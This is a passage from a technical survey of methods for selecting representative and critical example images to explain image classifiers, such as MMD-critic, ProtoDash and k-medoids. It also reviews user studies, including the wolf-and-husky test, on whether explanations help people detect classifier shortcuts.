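Even if all this worked, ExplainReduce could easily leave out a rare shortcut. In the earlier example, where 1% of the skin photographs contain rulers, a surrogate needed only for those photographs adds at most one percentage point of coverage. ExplainReduce would probably choose one that fits ordinary moles slightly better instead. Submodular pick is more likely to include a photograph with a ruler, provided the matrix has a column for rulers. If the ruler's coefficient were 0.8 in 100 out of 10,000 photographs, and the border of the mole averaged 0.3 in all of them, the ruler's importance would be √80 ≈ 8.9 and the border's √3,000 ≈ 54.8. Once the selection included a photograph that showed the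 border, further borders would add nothing, so a photograph with a ruler would have a good chance of being chosen next.

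## Selecting representative images without explanations

Submodular pick and heatmap clustering need an explanation for every image before they can select any. Another approach takes less computation because it selects images without explanations, using their similarity to one another to find a few that represent the whole collection. A person can then look at the selected images next to the classifier's predictions.

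These methods need a similarity score s(x, y) for any two images. It is usually 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. A developer can compute it from the pixels or from the features of a neural network.

### Keeping every image close to a selected one

K-medoids selects actual images as the centres of groups. It looks for a set S of a given size that brings each image as close as possible to its nearest selected image. In terms of similarity, it maximises

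F(S) = Σᵢ max over z in S of s(xᵢ, z)

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, compare the k-medoids rule with two simpler ones. One selects the images with the highest average similarity to the collection, which are typical but may nearly duplicate each other. The other selects images that are as far apart as possible, which favours extremes. For the category "mammal", the first might select dogs and cats, the second might select whales and bats, and the k-medoids rule might select otters and elephants.

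Suppose a collection has five photographs of dogs, four nearly identical ones on grass and one on snow. Two photographs have similarity 1 if they share a background and 0 otherwise. Selecting a grass photograph gives F = 4, so k-medoids selects one first. A second grass photograph would leave F at 4, while the snow photograph would raise it to 5, so k-medoids selects the snow photograph next.

This works because the grass photographs are almost identical. In a more realistic collection, 990 varied photographs might show grass and 10 snow. If selecting a second grass photograph raised the average similarity within the grass group from 0.90 to 0.92, it would add 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 to F. A snow photograph could add at most 10, so k-medoids would select the second grass photograph.

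### Matching the whole collection

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, selects prototypes and then looks for criticisms, the images that these prototypes represent badly. It chooses prototypes that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) ΣΣ s(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) ΣΣ s(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) ΣΣ s(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here the x are the n images in the collection and the z are the m prototypes. The first term is the average similarity within the collection and doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second term lowers MMD² when the prototypes resemble many images, and the third raises it when they resemble one another. MMD-critic greedily adds, at each step, the image that gives the lowest MMD².

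In the dog example, 17 of the 25 pairs in the first term have a similarity of 1 (counting each photograph paired with itself), which gives 0.68.

| Prototypes | First term | Second term | Third term | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grass | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Two grass | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| One grass, one snow | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Two grass, one snow | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

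When limited to two prototypes, MMD-critic selects two nearly identical grass photographs and omits the snow photograph. If it included the snow photograph, half the prototypes would show snow, compared with a fifth of the collection. It selects the snow photograph as the third prototype.

When a collection has two groups as sharply separated as these, MMD² equals 2(p − q)², where p is the rare group's share of the collection and q is its share of the prototypes. Including one rare image among m prototypes therefore lowers MMD² only if m is greater than 1/(2p). If 1% of skin photographs contained a ruler, MMD-critic would need more than 50 prototypes before it included one of those photographs. Someone with time to look at ten prototypes would see only groups that make up more than 5% of the collection.

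Greedy selection also has a weaker guarantee here than in submodular pick. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, lists conditions under which greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. One condition is that different images have almost no similarity. In a collection of 1,000 images, the similarity between any two can be at most about a billionth of an image's similarity to itself, and a few images could hardly summarise such a collection.

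The dog example breaks this condition, and its returns do not diminish. Adding the snow photograph to one grass prototype worsens MMD² by 0.10, but adding it to two improves it by 0.04. Greedy selection can still work well without the guarantee. Kim and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits by giving each new image the label of its nearest prototype. MMD-critic's prototypes did about as well as, or better than, those from k-medoids and another method.

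### Finding what the prototypes miss

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares an image's average similarity to the collection with its average similarity to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ s(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ s(x, zⱼ)

f is positive when the prototypes include too few images like x, and negative when they include too many. With only grass prototypes, f is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the snow photograph and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for each grass photograph.

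MMD-critic ignores the sign and selects the set of criticisms C that maximises

Σ |f(x)| + log det K

The sum runs over the images in C, and K is the table of similarities between them. The second term encourages variety. For two images with similarity s, the determinant of K is 1 − s², so its logarithm is 0 if the images have nothing in common, −1.66 if s is 0.9, and minus infinity if they are identical.

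With only one criticism in the dog example, the snow photograph ties with the remaining grass photographs, because |f| is 0.2 for all of them. With two, the variety term rules out a second grass photograph, so the snow photograph must be included. Using the sign of f would have singled out the snow photograph immediately. Exact ties will be rare with real photographs, but an image can still become a criticism because the prototypes include too many like it.

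Kim and colleagues also ran MMD-critic on two dog breeds from ImageNet. The criticisms, which are images that the prototypes represent poorly, included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A classifier might still handle all of these images correctly, so it has to be run on them to find out.

*MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) finds prototypes and criticisms together. It links each image to its nearest neighbours and calculates an MMD score for it. Images whose scores differ sharply from their neighbours' are criticisms, and images in areas where the scores barely change can be prototypes. On handwritten digits, a simple classifier that used only MARGIN's criticisms as examples made many more errors than one that used MMD-critic's. The researchers count this as a success because criticisms should be unrepresentative. But smudged or mislabelled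 digits are unrepresentative too, so the test doesn't show which method's criticisms are more useful for finding a classifier's faults.

### Weighting the prototypes

MMD-critic omitted the snow photograph because every prototype counts equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype a weight of zero or more. At each step, their method selects the image with the highest value of

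(1/n) Σ s(x, xᵢ) − Σ wⱼ s(x, zⱼ)

and then recalculates all the weights to minimise MMD². The formula is the witness function with weights wⱼ in place of 1/m, and ProtoDash keeps its sign, so it always selects the image that the current prototypes underrepresent most.

In the dog example, ProtoDash first selects a grass photograph and gives it a weight of 0.8. The formula then gives 0 for the other grass photographs and 0.2 for the snow photograph, so ProtoDash selects the snow photograph next, with a weight of 0.2, and MMD² falls to 0. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat prototypes with low weights as criticisms, so the same procedure finds both prototypes and criticisms.

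Weights can make a selection harder for people to interpret. *UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) points out that k-medoids also has implicit weights, because some prototypes represent many more images than others. On CIFAR-10 these weights were consistently uneven. The paper argues that uneven weights can bias people's perception, and that rare classes often get poor prototypes with little weight.

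Their method, UniPROT, makes each prototype represent an equal share of the collection. With two prototypes for five dog photographs, each has to represent 2.5 photographs. If one prototype shows grass and the other snow, the snow prototype represents the snow photograph and 1.5 grass photographs that it does not resemble, so the total similarity is 3.5. Two grass prototypes score 4, one for each grass photograph, so UniPROT omits the snow photograph too, until it can select a third prototype.

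In tests on digits and on a version of CIFAR-10 with some rare classes, UniPROT's prototypes were better than those of k-medoids at classifying images from the rare classes. However, UniPROT selected them from a separate collection with the same number of images from each class. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have such a collection.

### Choosing examples for a learner

Bayesian Teaching selects examples by what someone would infer from them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give its formula:

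P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ is the fact about the classifier that the person should learn, and x is a possible set of examples. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a learner who sees x will infer Θ. P(x) can encode a preference, for instance for smaller sets, and the sum runs over all possible sets. If three sets are equally preferred and would lead the learner to infer Θ with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the teacher selects them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Software can instead always take the set with the highest probability.

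Yang and colleagues describe an earlier study of a classifier that represents each class by an average position in a feature space. The learner was a model of the same type that received only three images per class. The researchers selected the images from which this learner was most likely to recover the original model's class averages.

Examples chosen to convey an average can still leave out rare images. Suppose a feature is 1 for dogs on snow and 0 for dogs on grass, and its average over the five photographs is 0.2. A learner who averages the examples would infer 0 from two grass photographs and 0.5 from one of each. Since 0 is closer to 0.2, the teacher would omit the snow photograph. The teacher would include it if Θ were instead how the classifier labels dogs on snow.

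So the choice of Θ matters a great deal, and someone looking for shortcuts needs a Θ that concerns unusual images. The model of the learner also has to be realistic. Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate one produces confusing explanations, and a person looking at six photographs may not reason like a statistical model.

### Summarising the data or the classifier

K-medoids and MMD-critic can run without any classifier. If most of the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, the prototypes will probably show it. From them, a developer can learn that snow is a possible shortcut, but not whether the network uses it. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) write in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that running a model on such prototypes and criticisms can reveal its weaknesses. A developer can also use the model's outputs or internal features to select the images.

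One way to use the outputs is to adapt a method by Bien and Tibshirani, which Vidal and Ferry describe. Each prototype covers the images close to it, and the method minimises

uncovered images + wrongly covered images + λ × number of prototypes

An image is uncovered if no prototype of its own class is close to it, and it counts as wrongly covered once for each nearby prototype of another class. The prototypes summarise the data if the method uses true labels, and would summarise how the classifier divides the images if the method used the classifier's predicted labels instead. If the classifier labelled the dog on snow "wolf", that photograph would need its own "wolf" prototype to be covered, and the method would add one if λ was less than 1.

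For a more detailed comparison, Poché and colleagues describe a proposal to measure the distance between two images using the activations in the network's last hidden layer. In the dog example, if the network ignored the background, all five photographs could have a similarity close to 1. Any of them would then be a good prototype, and there would be no criticisms to select. If the network's features distinguished grass from snow, the photographs would form two groups.

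Finding two groups would still not prove that the network uses the snow for its answer, because the last layer may give that feature a weight of zero. Features from a different network are even weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues used features from a residual network to select photographs of dogs from ImageNet, so their selection shows which photographs are typical for that network. Another classifier may group them differently.

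Qiu and colleagues show how much the choice of network matters. They used three families of invented creatures, each changing gradually from one extreme (position 0) to another (position 1). With features from ResNet-50, the k-medoids rule selected two creatures at average positions of 0.38 and 0.88. With features from ViT-B/16, which has a different architecture, it selected creatures at 0.11 and 0.38. A rule that maximised distance selected 0 and 1 with both networks, and the k-medoids rule also gave the same best three creatures with both.

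The formula that converts distances into similarities also affects which images are selected. MMD-critic often uses exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two images and γ is a setting. For two images with d² = 2, the similarity is 0.82 if γ is 0.1, but only 0.14 if γ is 1. With a small γ, nearly all the images fall into one group, and as γ grows they separate until each image is its own group.

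*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes networks that learn prototypes during training and classify new images by comparing them with these prototypes. These networks don't help someone who has to check an existing black-box classifier. That person can compare images only by the classifier's output probabilities or by another network's features. Two photographs can both get 0.95 for "wolf", one because of the animal's head and the other because of the snow, and the probabilities would not separate them.

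### What an explanation adds to an example

Suppose the classifier labels a photo of a husky on snow "wolf". A person can see that the label is wrong, but the cause could be the snow, the dog's pose, its fur or the framing of the photo. Poché and colleagues mention a similar problem with two objects that are red and round. A person may think the model treats them as similar because of their colour, when it uses their shape.

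Further examples can narrow down the cause. If the classifier correctly labelled a husky in the same pose on grass, the person would suspect the background. That image could be a natural counterfactual, which is the most similar image in the collection that gets a different label. But Poché and colleagues cite an argument that good natural counterfactuals are hard to find, because a collection rarely contains two photographs that are nearly alike. Even the closest pair of huskies will probably differ in more than the background.

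LIME makes such comparisons within a single photograph, so its explanation summarises about 1,000 queries instead of one. Someone with the same access could run those queries without LIME but could not easily read 1,000 results.

Explanations can also help select examples. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) combines LIME with another method, SAGE, to find the pixels that matter most for each class of handwritten characters. It selects examples that resemble the class prototype in those pixels, even if they differ elsewhere. This may make the typical shape clearer, but it favours examples with the expected features, so it is poorly suited to finding unusual ones. The selection will also be wrong if LIME highlights the wrong pixels.

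Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, studied mathematically how much explanations help an auditor who already sees a model's predictions. The auditor sends inputs to the owner of a hidden model and receives a label and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a given feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the label. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. If the label changes in 1% of all such pairs, the auditor must test about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one where it changes.

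With counterfactual explanations, one query is enough to identify a linear classifier. The owner returns the closest input with a different label, and the change between the two inputs is proportional to the classifier's coefficients. Suppose the score is 0.6 × snow + 0.8 × head + 0 × collar − 0.5, the label is "wolf" if the score is positive, and all three features are 1. The nearest point on the boundary has snow at 0.46 and head at 0.28. These features fell by 0.54 and 0.72, which have the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.8. Collar stays at 1 because the classifier ignores it.

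An anchor explanation may give the auditor no new information. An anchor is a region around the input in which all, or nearly all, inputs get the same label. If a linear classifier has no constant term, doubling or halving every feature never changes the label. In the worst case, the anchor contains only such rescaled copies of the input, whose labels the auditor could have worked out without it. Typical anchors were much more useful in experiments. On the Adult income data, they let the auditor estimate the coefficients at least as accurately with less than half as many queries.

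For decision trees, the explanation was the path an input takes through the tree. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the tree's size, but the average was far lower. For a tree with 1,158 nodes trained on the Adult data, the auditor needed 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit data, it needed 54, compared with 905 for random testing.

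These results assume that the owner tells the truth. If the owner might give false anchors, Yadav and colleagues recommend random testing without explanations, because checking the anchors can take more queries than the anchors save. The auditor also has to know which feature to ask about, so the results don't cover a search for unknown shortcuts.

Yadav and colleagues studied only linear classifiers and trees on tabular data, but part of the counterfactual argument applies to any classifier. If the closest input with a different label also has a different value for the feature, the auditor can change that value back. The resulting input is closer to the original, so it must have the original label. This proves that changing the feature alone can change the label. If that closest input has the same value for the feature, a nonlinear classifier may still use the feature for other inputs.

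Counterfactuals that people can interpret are hard to find for photographs. If the features are pixels, the closest image with a different label usually looks the same as the original to a person, because tiny changes spread over many pixels can mislead a deep network. A useful counterfactual would change something people can name, such as the snow, and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

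## What people detect from explanations and examples

A faithful surrogate or a well-chosen set of images is useful only if the person looking at it notices what is wrong with the classifier. Researchers can test this by giving people a classifier with a known fault and counting how many find it.

### The wolf and husky test

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features that an early layer of the Inception network extracted from these photographs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

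The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

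| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow mentioned it after seeing the explanations. But the other 12 had already suggested snow, among other patterns, from the photographs alone, and 17 of the 27 students distrusted the classifier from the start.

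No separate group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they had a second look. *Two4Two* (2021), which introduces an artificial image dataset for such experiments, criticises the 2016 study for having no baseline comparison. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, add that it had no sham explanations, which highlight parts of the picture without using the classifier. Sham explanations would show whether highlighting helps only because it makes people pay more attention.

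The students also never saw a good classifier. If explanations make people more suspicious in general, their trust in a good one might have fallen too.

The flaw was also unusually easy to find, because snow is easy to see and name and the ten photographs included one exception of each kind. If only 1% of a collection were huskies on snow, a random sample of ten photographs would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Since every student saw the same ten photographs, the test provides no evidence about how to select images.

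### Selecting explained texts

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick, their procedure for selecting explained examples, only on text. They began with simulated users, programs following a fixed rule, that had to choose the better of two classifiers of product reviews. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so its presence made one class twice as likely. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of each class and didn't help distinguish them. The two classifiers had almost the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points.

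The simulated user looked at a few explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then used the explanations to estimate how many validation predictions would change without the marked features, and chose the classifier with fewer changes. Across 800 runs, it chose the better classifier most often when it saw LIME explanations selected by submodular pick. The advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations, probably because it could mark only features it had seen, and submodular pick avoids showing the same ones repeatedly. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw, which a person checking a real classifier can't do.

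The experiment with people used the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier. The original was more accurate on held-out posts, but the cleaned version did better on new web pages. Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion saw the two classifiers' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each method of selecting posts had 100 participants. According to Madsen and colleagues, 89% chose the better classifier with submodular pick and 75% with random selection. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance in groups of this size.

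Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the workers knew they had to pick one of two classifiers. Deciding whether a single classifier is good enough is harder, because there is nothing to compare it with. No group chose using only the posts and predictions, without explanations, so the experiment supports selecting examples carefully more directly than explaining them.

Other crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explained posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. The workers had no training in machine learning and spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round. Accuracy on the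 web pages improved more with submodular pick than with random selection, though it improved with both. By the end, workers had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection.

An image classifier would be harder to repair this way. A developer can automatically delete the word "Posting" from every text, but would have to find and edit out the snow in each photograph, or collect different photographs.

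None of these experiments with submodular pick used images, so even together with the wolf and husky result, they don't show that submodular pick helps people find shortcuts in image classifiers.

Some newer tools let people choose the examples themselves. The interface in *ExCritique* (2026) lets them filter explained examples by whether the prediction was correct and by several scores for the quality of the explanation. In two clicks, one participant could find examples that scored high on one measure and low on another, which had required tedious scrolling in a simpler interface. This feedback is about how easily people could search and doesn't show whether they found hidden shortcuts.

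### Learning from examples alone

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study of MMD-critic, their method for selecting prototypes and criticisms. Four participants each answered 21 questions, three of them for practice. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. The researchers varied which images represented the groups. Jitkrittum's slides reproduce these details.

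| Images shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| All images (100 per group) | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |

Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The selected images seem to have helped, and people did no better with all the images than with a random selection. But four participants are far too few to establish that adding criticisms to prototypes helps, especially as the standard deviation for prototypes alone was 41 percentage points. The researchers' slides give the number of participants as three.

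The participants also had to identify the animal's true group, not predict a classifier's answer. The study suggests that prototypes and criticisms can help people learn a category, but it didn't test whether they help anyone find a fault in a network.

Examples can also be as effective as explanations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which highlighting important regions was no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. *Two4Two* treats example images with the classifier's answers as a strong baseline, and arranges them in a grid so that people can quickly compare features across rows and columns. An explanation method should therefore have to outperform a good display of examples, not just a single photograph with a label.

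### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. They recruited 1,150 people online and used three tasks, one of which repeated the wolf and husky test with a similar set of photographs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. The classifier had misclassified half of the studied examples, so someone who only identified the animal would do badly.

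Some participants saw explanations during the study phase, some saw none, and some saw sham maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture. Nobody saw explanations during the test, because a highlighted region might give away the answer. Each group had about 30 people, and each participant was in only one group.

In the third round of the wolf and husky task, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, and people with sham maps predicted 61.4%. People with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal gradients, predicted 84.1%, and people with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, predicted 78.1%. These results are much better evidence than the 2016 test, since neither a second look nor extra attention can explain the improvement.

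The other two tasks gave weaker results. One used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The other used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a ResNet-50 often confused. The table shows accuracy over all three rounds, divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations, so 1.10 means 10% more correct predictions.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
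|---|---|---|---|
| Sham map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The improvement was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad on wolves and huskies, and for saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on leaves. No method produced a significant improvement on foxes.

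Colin and colleagues suggest that these maps show which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which features of those parts. If a map highlights snow, a person can guess the rule immediately. But both kinds of fox have ears, so if a map highlights a fox's ears, the classifier might be using their shape, their size or the colour of the fur. Consistent with this, the methods helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, but it also highlights regions, so it probably has the same limitation.

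Deletion scores did not predict which methods helped people. In the two tasks where explanations were useful, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. A technically better explanation therefore will not necessarily help users more. But an explanation that helps people must also be faithful, or it will teach them the wrong rule.

### Finding a shortcut without a hint

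The participants in Colin's experiment knew that they had to work out the classifier's rule. Adebayo and colleagues tested a situation closer to an ordinary check before deployment, where nobody has mentioned a shortcut. They trained networks on images in which one category had an artificial tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding this feature to images from other categories made it assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

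They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants were told about possible shortcuts. One group saw only predictions. The study also tested three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which highlights important pixels; TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on named concepts; and influence functions, which find the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

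| Explanation | Sound, no hint | Defective, no hint | Sound, hint | Defective, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that used TCAV clearly rejected the defective classifier, and only when given a hint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective for finding unknown shortcuts.

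The ratings are a little more encouraging. Without a hint, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the defective classifier one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. That difference could help someone choose between two classifiers, but someone checking only the defective one would rate it 3, the middle of the scale, which is not a clear warning. People with influence functions gave a 3 in every case, so these explanations made them more cautious but didn't help them tell the classifiers apart.

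Explanations also produced false alarms. The researchers compared the highlighted pixels with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, four highlighting methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on the defective network and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the sound one. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it. The methods were also poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

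This study did not test LIME either. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. However, it relies on an automatic measure instead of human judgements, and differences that software can detect may be too subtle for a person to notice.

When someone already suspects a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking images that contain it and generating explanations for the category it is linked to. Because these explanations can raise false alarms, it makes sense to also add or remove the feature and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this test to confirm that a horse classifier relied on a source tag.

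### Believing wrong predictions

Explanations may also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 small studies, with 950 participants in total, to test Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the image with parts of training images.

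In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Most of the photographs showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
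| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But the study had no group without explanations, because a photograph with neither a species name nor an explanation would have given people nothing to judge. The study therefore can't show how much of this belief the explanations caused, and how much may have come from an assumption that computers are usually right.

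A harder task reduced this problem by showing explanations for four possible species at once. Participants had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the network was right, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, but only 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, the figure for Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing, so the explanations were least useful when people needed to notice a mistake.

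*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these studies were unfair to the methods that use training images. Participants did not see the scores that these methods use to compare image parts, and they had to give detailed ratings of vague qualities, which people rate inconsistently. These problems weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not those for Grad-CAM.

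Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly after they learned how well they had done, and several said they had expected to do better.

### Discussing explanations with a chatbot

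People might use explanations better if they could ask questions about them. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people from various academic fields who had never been involved in research on explanations. Participants saw five photographs. Three networks had given each photograph the same label, and participants saw an explanation of each network's answer. For each photograph, they had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

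One third of the participants then discussed an explanation with LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that can process images. Another third used EMCEE, a version of the same chatbot that the researchers had trained on artificial conversations about explanations. The rest read about the explanation by themselves for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test, on which guessing would score 33%.

| Explanation | Before, all groups | After reading | After LLaVA-1.5 | After EMCEE |
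|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 60% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 24% | 28% | 44% |

Before the conversations, people with LIME did hardly better than guessing. EMCEE raised their accuracy to 52%, an improvement of four correct choices out of 25, but each figure after the conversations comes from only five people. The evidence that EMCEE helped is stronger for all four methods combined, where its advantage over the other groups was statistically significant.

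The researchers deliberately chose photographs for which the more accurate networks had more sensible explanations, because they wanted to test whether people understood the explanations. They acknowledge that explanations are not always faithful or useful for choosing a network. In an ordinary collection of photographs, the best network might have a strange-looking explanation, and people who picked the network with the most sensible explanation would choose the wrong one.

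After talking to EMCEE, people also trusted the explanation methods more. Average trust in LIME rose from 4.20 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale, although 12 of the 25 choices were still wrong. Average trust in integrated gradients rose from 3.85 to 4.50, although people still chose the wrong network more often than the right one.
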